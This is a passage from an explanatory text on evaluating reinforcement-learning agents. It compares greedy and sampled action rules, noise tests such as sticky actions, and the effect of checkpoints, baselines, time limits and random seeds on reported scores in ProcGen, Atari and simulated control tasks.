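| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the sampled policy scored about five times the random floor, while the greedy policy scored below the floor in all six training runs. An evaluator who tested only the greedy policy would conclude that training had made the agent worse than random. In Fruitbot, however, the greedy policy scored higher than the sampled policy in all six runs, so no fixed correction can convert sampled scores into greedy scores. The differences in Starpilot, Bigfish and Dodgeball could be due to chance.

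Results on Heist show why the comparison with random play matters even when actions are sampled. An agent scores 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise, so the average scores imply that the greedy policy completed about 5% of the new levels, the sampled policy about 29%, and random play about 32%. The difference between 29% and 32% could be chance, so the sampled policy's 29% doesn't show that the agent learned anything useful.

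The floor also changes how we read the *generalisation gap*, the return on training levels minus the return on new ones. In Heist, the gap was 1.54 points under the sampled rule and 0.71 under the greedy rule. The greedy policy scored below the random floor on both sets of levels, so its smaller gap means only that it failed almost equally on both. It doesn't show that the agent copes better with new levels, as a smaller gap usually would suggest.

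Keshari considers two explanations for greedy scores below the floor. The agent may repeat a failing sequence of moves that random play would eventually break, as in the corridor. Or several buttons may do the same thing and split the probability between them. If three buttons move the agent left and each has a probability of 0.2, while "down" has 0.3, the greedy rule picks "down", although an agent that samples its actions would move left twice as often as down.

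To test the second explanation, Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before choosing the most probable effect. This changed the kind of move on 38% of steps in Miner, 61% in Coinrun and 73% in Heist, but it did not raise the scores, and the average in Miner fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Split probabilities are therefore an unlikely explanation, though the test is imperfect because some buttons are equivalent only in certain states. Nobody has yet shown directly that loops caused the low scores.

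The games fit the loop explanation fairly well. In Miner, Coinrun and Heist, where sampling clearly helped, the agent has to find its way through a level and can get stuck in one place. Fruitbot scrolls forward continually, so an agent can't move back and forth in front of the same obstacle.

### What policy entropy can show

Researchers often use *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities, to judge whether training has finished. It is

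$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s).$$

Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability. With ProcGen's 15 actions, it reaches its maximum of ln 15, about 2.71, when all are equally likely. High entropy might therefore suggest that an agent hasn't learned what to do.

But an agent that always moves left, choosing evenly among three equivalent buttons, has an entropy of ln 3, about 1.10, even though it is not undecided about where to move. To find out how common this is, Keshari copied the game at 400 moments of random play, pressed each button from the same starting point and compared the results. The games had only 4 to 11 distinct actions. Between 32% and 66% of the agents' measured entropy came from the choice among buttons with identical effects. In Miner, counting equivalent buttons as one reduced the entropy from 2.08 to 0.72.

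Keshari then treated an entropy above 2.0 as a warning sign, which flagged the agents in six of the eight games. Four of the six flagged agents scored clearly above the floor when sampled, including those in Miner and Fruitbot. The Heist agent had the highest entropy, 2.57, and did no better than chance on new levels. So high entropy alone isn't evidence of failure, but it is a reason to compare the agent with the floor.

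We can also use entropy as a warning that the two rules may give different scores, but not to predict which score will be higher. Miner and Fruitbot had almost the same entropy, yet the greedy rule ruined one agent's score and improved the other's.

### How far the ProcGen results reach

Keshari's agents were weak. They trained for 8 million steps, while ProcGen agents usually train for 25 million, and with fewer games running in parallel. On the ProcGen designers' scale, where 0 is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen and 1 is the top score, they averaged 0.19 on new levels. They scored between −0.02 and 0.14 in Dodgeball, Bigfish, Bossfight and Coinrun, so a score above the random floor in those games is not evidence of much skill.

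Keshari also trained agents for 25 million steps in three games, but changed other settings too. In Heist, the sampled policy's return on training levels rose to 6.94, nearly twice its floor of 3.54, while its return on new levels stayed near chance at 3.00. The greedy policy still scored below the floor on new levels, at 0.92. The problem in Heist therefore persists with more training, but we don't know whether the same is true in Miner. All the results come from PPO agents on the easy setting of 8 of ProcGen's 16 games.

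Most published ProcGen scores come from sampled rather than greedy actions, though often not by an explicit decision. Keshari examined the released code of twelve earlier projects. Eleven tested agents on new levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of agents trained like PPO. In nine of the eleven, the line that runs the test doesn't specify a rule; three rely on a default setting, and six reuse the sampling code from training. The audit shows that a reader often has to inspect the code to learn which policy was tested, but it does not show that any published score is wrong.

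### Forty agents and eleven rules in Atari

According to Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, agents such as PPO commonly sample actions in training and act greedily in the test. They trained five PPO agents on each of eight Atari games for 10 million steps, then tested each agent for 100 episodes under each of eleven action-selection rules, including the greedy rule and softmax sampling at five temperatures. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary sampled rule, and lower temperatures are closer to the greedy rule.

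| Game | Greedy | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 984 | 1,106 | 1,056 |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Breakout | 153.8 | 198.0 | 242.0 | 205.2 |
| Enduro | 775 | 787 | 780 | 678 |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 22,803 | 31,318 | 19,290 | 13,740 |
| Pong | 21.00 | 20.99 | 20.95 | 20.84 |
| Q*bert | 3,894 | 3,778 | 3,440 | 2,405 |

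In Breakout, ordinary sampling scored 33% more than the greedy rule, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 scored 57% more. The sampled scores were also more consistent. Jang and colleagues suspect that the greedy agents fell into repetitive patterns, but they did not check recordings of the games for them. The explanation is plausible because a paddle that always responds the same way can send the ball round the same path without hitting another brick.

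They report that some randomness beat the greedy rule in five of the eight games. But the count uses the best of ten alternatives in each game, chosen after seeing the scores, so chance favours the alternatives. Ordinary sampling beat the greedy rule in only three games (Alien, Breakout and Freeway), and the gains in Alien and Freeway were small.

The study's warning about instability also needs careful interpretation. According to its abstract, the coefficient of variation in Pong (the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean) rose from 0.00 to 2.90 as the policy became more random. The 2.90 comes from an artificial rule that removes the two least likely actions and greatly flattens the probabilities of the others. It is so large partly because the average score under that rule was only 2.8 points. Under ordinary sampling, the coefficient was 0.03, and the agents won nearly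 every rally.

Jang and colleagues attribute the harm from sampling to PPO's critic. When an agent took an action to which it gave a low probability, the outcome was often worse than the critic had predicted, so they infer that the critic overestimates rare actions. But this would happen even with a perfectly accurate critic, because the critic predicts the average outcome over all the actions the policy might take, and a well-trained policy gives low probabilities to actions that are worse than average. The critic also plays no part in choosing actions during a test. A simpler explanation is that sampling sometimes picks bad actions, which do a lot of damage in some games. In Q*bert, where a wrong hop can be fatal, the score with ordinary sampling was 38% lower than with greedy actions.

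### When a mistake ends the episode

An older experiment with simulated bodies fits this explanation. In *Critic Regularized Regression*, Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) trained agents only on recorded data. Their policy picks one of five Gaussian distributions and draws an action from it. For the test, they removed the noise within each Gaussian, so the agent executed the centre of the one it picked. This is close to the greedy rule, although the agent could still switch between the five centres.

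On simpler tasks, such as swinging up a pole or making a two-legged figure stand, removing the noise helped, but often only a little. It helped a lot for humanoids that had to run down a corridor or get past walls and gaps. Wang and colleagues note that the episode ends when the humanoid falls, so it can't recover from a mistake. Removing the noise rarely lowered the score on any task.

A small amount of sampling noise can cause frequent failures. Suppose, for illustration, that sampling actions makes a humanoid fall once in 1,000 steps on average. It would then fall in about 63% of runs meant to last 1,000 steps. An agent in a maze could make wrong turns at the same rate and lose almost nothing.

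The effect of randomness can also depend on how far training has progressed. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot policy that proposed eight random movements at each decision and a separate critic that chose the best one. This procedure reduced the average number of attempts from 8.5 to 4.9 for an early version of the policy. It made two later versions worse, which the report attributes to unnecessary exploration by policies that were already nearly finished. The critic helped choose the movements, so this isn't a direct comparison of the sampled and greedy rules, but it suggests that randomness helps most while a policy still repeats the same mistakes.

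### Choosing the rule

To predict how an agent will perform in deployment, an evaluator should test it with the same rule for choosing actions that it will use there. If an operator will run the agent greedily in Miner, a greedy score of 0.60 is the right figure, even if the agent could score much higher by sampling. If the operator hasn't chosen a rule, the evaluator can compare several on one set of episodes and then test the best one on new episodes, so that a lucky result doesn't inflate the final score.

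To find out what the agent has learned, an evaluator should test both sampled and greedy actions and measure a random policy's score on the same levels. A score well above random under either rule is evidence that the agent has learned something useful about the game, while a low score under one rule is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. In Heist, neither rule beat random on new levels, so there is much better reason to suspect that the agent learned little that carries over there than in Miner.

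The skill gap also depends on whether the agent samples its actions or picks them greedily. The best possible return in a test is the same either way, but Miner's greedy policy scores 5.33 points lower than its sampled policy, so its skill gap is 5.33 points larger. The operator can recover those points without further training by switching from greedy to sampled actions.

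## When noise exposes a real weakness

Switching between sampled and greedy actions changes the randomness inside the agent. An evaluator can also add randomness to the environment, and a low score in such a test sometimes reveals a weakness that a noise-free test would not show.

Testing with action noise is useful in Atari games, for example. The games are deterministic, so an agent can get a high score by finding one good sequence of button presses and repeating it.

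### The Brute

Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm built to exploit this, which they call the Brute. It remembers games as a tree. Each node stands for one complete history, meaning everything the agent has done and seen since the game began, and each branch from it is an action. After a game, the Brute works backwards from the end and updates the value of every action it took:

$$\hat q(h, a) = r + \gamma \max_{b}\, \hat q(h', b)$$

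Here h is the history so far, r is the reward for action a, and h′ is the resulting history. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity and γ is 1, so the estimate is the best return the Brute has found from that point. The game is deterministic, so the Brute only has to try an action once to learn what it does. In the next game, the Brute follows the best branch it knows, but less than 1% of the time it acts at random to look for a better one.

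The Brute does not generalize between similar situations. If an enemy is one pixel further left than before, the Brute treats this as a new history and uses nothing it learned from the old one.

Machado and colleagues compared it with DQN and with Sarsa, the algorithm from the cliff-walking task. They gave Sarsa hand-designed descriptions of the screen. They trained each algorithm for 50 million frames without noise, then again from scratch with 25% sticky actions. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes of training.

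| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

Without noise, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. In an earlier comparison with a different test procedure, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. With sticky actions, it lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders.

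If a memorised sequence changes button 20 times, and each change has a 75% chance of taking effect on its first frame, the whole sequence plays out exactly as recorded only 0.3% of the time. A one-frame delay seldom matters to DQN, which chooses its next action from the current screen. For the Brute, the slightly different screen usually belongs to a history it has not encountered, so it has no basis for choosing its next action.

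### Why one collapse means more than a general decline

An agent's score can fall under noise because the game has become harder or because the agent was brittle. Other agents' scores in the same test help us tell which. DQN averaged 3,123 in Asterix with sticky actions, about 2,800 points more than the Brute, so the Brute's skill gap there is at least that large. We couldn't have worked this out from the Brute's own two scores, because its fall of 6,601 points might have been mostly due to the game becoming harder.

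If every agent had lost a similar share of its score, a harder game would have been the more likely explanation. Sarsa's losses of 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders are a mild sign of this. Both are too large to be chance over 24 training runs, so "barely affected" describes DQN better than Sarsa. Machado and colleagues noticed a decline from earlier published results for both DQN and Sarsa in only three of 60 games: Breakout, Gopher and Pong. Two very different algorithms are unlikely to share a brittleness, and in Breakout and Pong a paddle that turns late can miss the ball, so the noise probably does make those games harder.

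Because every agent trained with the noise, lack of practice can't explain the Brute's collapse either. Many other noise tests add the noise only after training. Machado and colleagues reproduce one such test of HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks, in 61 games. Agents that had memorised their way through noise-free games did much worse under several kinds of mild noise. Agents that had trained with random disturbances scored lower without noise but held up better with it, much like the detour-walker in the earlier example.

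### The form of the noise

Q\*bert, where one wrong hop can be fatal, shows why the form of the noise matters. Suppose the environment replaces one action in 20 with a random one, and at the pyramid's edge a third of the random choices are fatal. Each decision there then carries a 1.7% risk of death. After 50 of them, 57% of agents will have fallen, however well they play. An agent can reduce the risk only by keeping away from the edge, which the game may not allow. We can learn little about an agent from a low score in this test unless we also know the best score possible.

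Sticky actions give an agent time to react. An agent that hops towards the edge can switch to doing nothing before it lands. The old command then has a 6% chance of persisting for two more frames and a 0.4% chance of persisting for four. Under a random delay of the same average length, the agent has less control because the old command continues until the delay ends, whatever the agent selects in the meantime.

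Evaluators have also tried changing where the game starts or how long each action lasts. The table draws mainly on Machado and colleagues' comparison.

| Test | What it can expose | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Random number of idle frames at the start | Replay of one fixed sequence | A sequence memorised for each start; has no effect in Freeway |
| Start from a moment in a person's game | Dependence on familiar openings | A sequence memorised for each start; scores from different starts aren't comparable |
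| Random frame skip | Dependence on exact timing | Slow reactions, because each new action takes effect at once |
| Unpredictable delay | Dependence on instant control | Results vary with the hardware, and fast hardware may remove the delay |
| Uniformly random actions | Memorised sequences | Ruins good policies where one wrong move is fatal |
| Sticky actions | Memorised sequences | Memorised levels, if the agent looks at the screen |

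Random starts are a weaker test than they seem, because a game that can begin with 0 to 30 idle frames has only 31 openings to memorise and is fully predictable after each one. That is why the Brute still does well with random starts. An agent can also keep exploiting a bug that needs perfectly timed presses, which Machado and colleagues mention as a possibility in Q\*bert. But random starts never interfere with the agent's actions, so a failure can't be the result of a forced mistake.

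### Agents that pass and have still memorised

An agent that copes with sticky actions is not replaying a fixed sequence of actions, but it may have memorised something else. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents in small mazes. Each agent had to collect two valuable objects, avoid two harmful ones and then pick up a key, for a maximum of 2.1 points. They varied the number of training mazes and then tested the agents on new ones. The table gives the average score of the three best agents in the simplest type of maze.

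| Mazes in training | Score on those mazes | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The agents trained on 10 mazes had learned almost nothing that carried over to new mazes. Yet when Zhang and colleagues tested agents on their training mazes with 25% sticky actions, which none of them had trained with, those trained on 10 mazes scored nearly as well as those trained on 10,000.

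The paths of individual agents suggest why. One agent trained on 10 mazes still collected everything of value in a familiar maze under sticky actions. When the noise pushed it one square off course, it stepped back and carried on. It had in effect memorised what to do in each square of the maze and the squares nearby, and its random choices during training had probably taken it to most of them. But when it started the same maze from an unfamiliar place, it got stuck in a corner and bumped into walls until its 200 steps ran out.

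Random starts revealed that agent's weakness but did not reveal the same weakness in another. Zhang and colleagues trained the second agent on 1,000 mazes in which each object was randomly made valuable or harmful, so it could do well only by remembering each maze. It handled both sticky actions and random starts because training on so many mazes had also taught it to navigate. Agents trained this way scored about 2.0 on their training mazes and −0.1 on new ones. No agent could have learned a rule for the new mazes, so the low score doesn't indicate a flaw in these agents, but it shows that an agent can pass both noise tests while relying on memory.

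Raising the noise did not separate the agents trained on 10 mazes from those trained on 10,000 at any level of stickiness, in either version of the test. In the main version, the environment repeats the action the agent *chose* one step earlier. Even at 99% stickiness, this is little more than a one-step delay, and agents still did well. In the other version, the environment repeats the action it last *executed*. At 99%, every agent failed because the environment kept repeating the initial "stay".

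In one pair of episodes, run in the same maze with the same 25% stickiness, the agent that had memorised 10 mazes finished about a point ahead of a better agent trained on 10,000, because a sticky action had pushed the better agent into a harmful object. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that a single noisy episode is weak evidence of an agent's ability.

Adding sticky actions and random starts during training didn't prevent memorisation either, though random starts slightly improved scores on new mazes. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing on separate levels, even when the environment is already noisy. Most Atari games can't generate new levels, but Machado and colleagues' version of the software lets researchers select different modes and difficulty settings, which can serve a similar purpose.

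### Agents that fail for lack of practice

An agent's failure on a noise test can also be misleading. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes Go-Explore, an algorithm that separates finding a good route through a game from learning to follow it reliably. In the search phase, it keeps an archive of situations it has reached, treating similar-looking frames as the same situation. It picks one from the archive, restores the emulator to that exact state, and takes up to 100 random actions, most of which repeat the previous action. It saves the sequence of actions if it reaches a new situation, or a known one with a better score.

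The search produces a recording, which is as brittle as the Brute's best branch. In the second phase, a neural network learns from ten such recordings while playing with sticky actions. It starts near the end of a recorded game and moves to earlier starting points as it improves. Ecoffet and colleagues did this for 11 difficult games, six of which appear below.

| Game | Best recorded score, no noise | Trained network, sticky actions |
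|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 613,815 | 1,422,628 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Solaris | 20,306 | 19,671 |
| Venture | 3,074 | 2,281 |
| Gravitar | 13,385 | 7,588 |

Across the 11 games, the score rose in seven, stayed the same in one and fell in three. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the network scored far more with noise than the recordings did without it. Someone who replayed a recording with sticky actions and saw it fail might have wrongly concluded that the game was too hard under noise or that Go-Explore could not play it.

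The drops in score are harder to interpret. Gravitar's 43% drop could mean that sticky actions make the game harder or that the network didn't learn enough. The comparison also favours the recordings, because each recorded score is the highest from a whole search, while the network's score is an average over 1,000 games.

Each Go-Explore search ran for 2 billion frames before the researchers extracted a recording, and the training that followed took another 10 billion in most games. An agent trained without noise may therefore need long training with it before failure shows a real limitation. The Brute did train with sticky actions, and after 50 million frames it still scored only 308 in Asterix. It failed because its design relies on remembering exact histories, which is useless when histories don't repeat. Go-Explore succeeded by replacing its recordings with a network that could respond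 to the screen.

### How the training method affects robustness

Agents that practise with noise can still fail because their training method handles it badly. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training simulated bodies to walk and run when the agent sees only a few recent frames. One was ordinary reinforcement learning from those frames. The other was *distillation*, in which an expert first learns with full knowledge of the body's state, and a student then learns to copy the expert from the frames alone. In the version that worked best, the expert shows what it would have done in situations the student gets into.

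Without motor noise, distillation gave the best results on all three tasks and took less time. Song and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to every command in two of the tasks, a walking humanoid and a walking dog, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Reinforcement learning generally improved relative to distillation as the noise increased, and outperformed it at the higher levels.

Their explanation is that the student can't fully observe the body's state. If the body moves predictably, each new frame helps narrow down that state. Motor noise keeps disturbing the body, so older frames become less informative and its state remains uncertain. The expert's action may depend on the details the student is missing. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it learns whatever actions work best given the frames. Consistent with this, giving the student more frames didn't help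 under noise, while it sometimes helped reinforcement learning.

Song and colleagues also found that, with the test noise at 0.2, students of some experts trained with more noise scored higher than students of the expert trained at that level. The difference was substantial for the humanoid. An expert trained with heavy noise probably acts more consistently across similar states, so a student that can't tell those states apart makes smaller mistakes. The advantage disappeared when the test had no motor noise. Because the student's limited vision is part of the problem, the results don't show how the two methods would compare if the student could see everything.

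An experiment in *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* doesn't have this complication. On the noisy cube-moving task described earlier, it compares methods that learn action values partly from recorded data. At the strongest noise level (a standard deviation of 0.25), the paper's method, ENQ, succeeded in 59.0% of attempts, compared with 48.4% for a standard multi-step method and 5.4% for a competing method called LQL.

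ENQ's estimates are deliberately optimistic. When an outcome is better than the current estimate, the error counts four times as much as when it is worse, which stops poor decisions later in the recorded data from making a good action look bad. But noise also produces good outcomes by luck. If an action earns 1 point half the time and nothing otherwise, purely by chance, its true value is 0.5, while ENQ's estimate m settles where the weighted errors balance:

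$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times (1 - m) = 0.2 \times 0.5 \times m, \qquad \text{so } m = 0.8.$$

The researchers could counteract this by lowering the estimates wherever ten separately trained value networks disagreed. With that correction and a higher optimism weight (0.95 instead of 0.8), success rose to 89.3%.

So the best possible success rate under this noise is probably near 90% or higher. That puts the skill gap at about 30 percentage points for standard ENQ and about 84 for LQL. Someone who had tried only LQL might have concluded that the noise made the task nearly impossible. The figures come from one task with four training runs per setting, and 89.3% was the best of eight settings, so it may be a little too high. Luck is still very unlikely to explain a gap as large as LQL's.

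### When robustness is part of the ability

Whether a failure under noise counts against an agent depends on what someone claims it can do. If the claim is that a robot with imprecise motors can stack cubes, coping with that imprecision is part of the task. The test should then use the kind and amount of noise that the real motors produce, because success with perfect motors would not show that the robot can do the task.

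Noise is sometimes a fair test even if the agent will never encounter it in use. People took high Atari scores as evidence that agents could look at a screen and decide what to do. A one-frame delay barely changes that task, so an agent whose score collapses under the delay was probably not doing what people thought. The noise should be mild enough that an agent that does respond to the screen loses little, which is why sticky actions suit Q\*bert better than random actions.

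If the claim is only that an agent has found a good solution, robustness to noise is a separate ability. Go-Explore's recordings prove that a route through *Montezuma's Revenge* exists and that the search can find it, even if the route can't be followed with unreliable controls. A memorised sequence may be enough for a machine that always starts in the same state and executes every command exactly.

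Large disturbances also test how fast an agent can adapt, which is a separate ability. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a bicycle altered so that turning the handlebars left steers the front wheel right. An experienced cyclist may need months to learn to ride it, even though they can still ride a normal bicycle.

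## Scores, baselines and repeated runs

After settling the reward, the noise and the rule for choosing actions, an evaluator must still decide how to judge the agent from its episode scores. This involves several choices, each of which can make the same agent look weak or strong.

### Which version of the agent to score

Training produces a long series of policies, and the choice of which to test matters because neighbouring versions often behave differently. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single learning update changed the greedy action of a DQN-type agent on Atari games in roughly 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates a change of that size would take, the median guess was 1,000.

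The churn continued late in training, with each update changing the agent's action in about 5% of states, even in Pong, where its play was arguably already perfect. So a change of action need not change the score where action gaps are small. In a less forgiving game such as Q\*bert, two checkpoints a few updates apart could score very differently, and the last one saved may be a bad one.

Reporting only the best checkpoint's score tends to overstate an agent's performance. Suppose 50 checkpoints all have a true average score of 100, and each test average has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The best of the 50 will typically score about 122 by luck alone.

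Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that the choice of scoring procedure had reversed a published ranking. An algorithm called CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's scores came from a procedure that involved taking a maximum, while DER's came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's procedure, it scored far above CURL's reported results.

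A running average over recent training episodes avoids relying on one lucky or unlucky checkpoint, but it doesn't describe any single policy. The DQN-type agent in the churn study learned from a new batch of data every 16 frames, so its policy changed more than 1,100 times during a five-minute game. The average also includes exploration noise, and while it is a good measure of how well an agent does during learning, it may understate how well the finished agent plays. If an operator plans to deploy the best checkpoint, the relevant score is that checkpoint's score on new episodes.

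### Two agents with the same average

Flageat and colleagues imagine two robots with the same expected return. One cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, while the other cooks a slightly worse breakfast every day. Similarly, a steady agent that scores 80 in half its episodes and 90 in the other half has the same mean score, 85, as an erratic agent that scores 100 in 85% of episodes and 0 in the rest.

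To compare such agents, Flageat and colleagues recommend the *lower confidence bound*,

$$\text{LCB}(\pi) = P_\pi - \alpha\,\sigma_\pi,$$

where P is the policy's typical return, σ is the spread of its returns from episode to episode, and α is the price the user puts on unpredictability. The table uses the mean for P and sets α to 1. The *interquartile mean* is the average after discarding the lowest and highest quarters of the scores.

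| Statistic | Steady agent | Erratic agent | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85 | 85 | How much will the agent earn per episode in the long run? |
| Median | 85 | 100 | How good is a typical episode? |
| Interquartile mean | 85 | 100 | How good is the middle half of episodes? |
| 5th percentile | 80 | 0 | How bad is a bad episode? |
| LCB, standard deviation as spread | 80 | 49 | What is the agent worth if inconsistency has a price? |
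| LCB, median absolute deviation as spread | 80 | 85 | The same, but ignoring rare extremes |

The surprising result in the last row comes from using the *median absolute deviation*, which is the median distance of the scores from their own median. Flageat and colleagues prefer it because a few odd results can't distort it when there are not many episodes. But most of the erratic agent's scores are exactly 100, so its deviation is zero and the bound includes no penalty for the burnt eggs. The standard deviation or the low percentiles are better when rare collapses matter.

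The choice of α also needs care. In a simulated four-legged walking task with action noise, SAC had an average return of 6,752 and a median absolute deviation of 119. Evolution strategies, a method that learns by making random changes to a network's weights, averaged 4,349 with a deviation of only 0.9. At the α of 2,000 that Flageat and colleagues chose for their table, SAC's bound is about −231,600 and that of evolution strategies is about 2,600. But SAC has the higher bound until α reaches roughly 20. SAC was clearly less consistent, but only a user who very strongly dislikes variation should call it worse.

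The erratic agent's lower confidence bound stays near 49 however long the test lasts, because more testing doesn't make the agent more consistent. Despite its name, the bound is different from the lower end of a confidence interval for the mean, since that interval narrows with more episodes. The 95% interval for this agent's mean runs from about 78 to 92 after 100 episodes and from 84.3 to 85.7 after 10,000.

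### Time limits

Many Atari tests stop a game after 5 or 30 minutes. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, point out that a trained agent never dies in easy games such as Atlantis, so its score is about six times higher with the 30-minute limit. Algorithms that all survive until the limit get almost the same score, which hides any difference in skill.

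A short step limit can also make a weak agent look better than it is. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the agent loses a point at every step. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) ran one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. It looked much better and more consistent with the shorter limits, because a stuck agent could lose only 200 or 500 points before the software moved it back to the start.

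Toromanoff and colleagues argue for no time limit, except that a game should end after five minutes without reward. However, long games have their own artefacts. In Asterix, the emulator sends a reward of minus one million when the score reaches one million, so their agent's reported scores fell to seemingly random values even though it was playing almost perfectly.

### Which human counts as 100%

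Researchers usually put Atari scores on a scale where random play counts as 0% and a human's score as 100%. The human is normally the professional tester from Mnih and colleagues' 2015 paper. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses that tester's scores. In Amidar, a maze game, random play scores 6 and the tester scored 1,720, while *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) lists a human world record of 104,159. Agent57, a DeepMind system, scored 29,660, which is 1,730% if the tester's score counts as 100% and 28% if the record does.

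Amidar is not unusual. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the median world record across 58 games was about 4,400% on the tester's scale. They used the records to re-examine Rainbow, an algorithm that adds six improvements to DQN. Rainbow's published median was about 200% on the same scale, and people had called results like this superhuman. The table gives the results when a world record counts as 100%.

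| Time limit | Rainbow's median score | Games in which it beat the record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 3 |

Changing the time limit raised the number of "superhuman" games from none to three, but the choice of human baseline mattered far more. Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow only once in most games, so another set of runs might give slightly different counts.

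World records are a harsh standard because a record is the best game anyone has reported, often after hours of play, whereas the agent's score is an average over 100 episodes with sticky actions. An agent that beats the tester plays better than one practised person did. If its score is still far below the record, much higher scores are possible, at least without the noise, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the difference is due to skill.

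Averaging the percentages over games is also a problem, because how far a score can exceed 100% varies enormously from game to game. According to *Agent57* (2020), the tester scored −4,337 in *Skiing* and the best possible score is −3,272, so no agent can exceed about 108%. In *Beam Rider*, the MuZero system reached 27,469%. MuZero had the highest mean and median over 57 games of all the systems compared, yet it did no better than random play in *Venture*. Agent57 had lower averages but beat the tester in every game.

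By 2020, an AI system had beaten the human tester's score on every game in the benchmark. The last was *Skiing*, which took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. Agents have not yet broken every world record. *Learnable Behavior Control* reports 24 records broken by its own agent and 18 by Agent57. Its agent scored 999,999 in *Asterix*, one point short of the record, which the emulator's counter may make impossible to beat.

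Results look much weaker when agents have less experience to learn from. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) tested agents on ten especially hard games with sticky actions and 200 million frames of training, about 39 days of play. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns from a single copy of the game and discovers reusable skills such as climbing down ladders. It had a mean of 54% of the tester's level, an interquartile mean of 65% and a median of 69%. None of the agents they compared scored above zero in Pitfall, although Go-Explore's network had done so using far more training and saved game states. Whether current agents are "superhuman at Atari" therefore depends on the human they are compared with, the games and the amount of training.

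### One agent is one sample

All of these scores describe particular trained agents, and a claim about an algorithm needs more evidence. Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each trained agent to an individual rat. If we time one rat in a maze a hundred times, we learn a great deal about that rat but little about its subspecies. Agents trained by the same algorithm also differ, because they start with different random weights and then meet different situations. Researchers control this randomness with a number called a *seed*, so they often call separate training runs "seeds".

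Suppose an evaluator trains N agents and tests each for E episodes. Let σ_a be the standard deviation of the agents' true averages and σ_e that of one agent's episode scores. The standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N E}}.$$

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 between agents (σ_a) and 30 between episodes (σ_e). Testing one agent for 100 episodes then gives a standard error of 20.2. A million episodes would reduce it only to 20.0, because extra episodes don't reduce the error due to variation between agents. Testing ten agents for ten episodes each gives a standard error of 7.0 from the same total of 100 episodes. An evaluator with only one agent also cannot estimate σ_a, and would calculate a standard error of 3 from the episodes alone instead of 20.2. The 100 episodes are still good evidence about that one agent's performance,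 which may be all an operator wants to know.

Agents trained with the same algorithm can perform very differently. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO 100 times to swing a pendulum upright, and 30% of the runs failed. Someone who trained a single agent would have a 30% chance of seeing a failure and might blame the algorithm, while someone who trained five would still have a 17% chance of seeing none.

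In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed significantly on a standard test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). The p-value exaggerates how surprising this is, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most lopsided split has a 1 in 126 chance of occurring. But five runs were clearly too few, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement-learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five or fewer.

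The choice of software also affected scores. Three published implementations of TRPO had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 with the same network design on the same running task. An evaluator who had tried only the third might have dismissed the algorithm.

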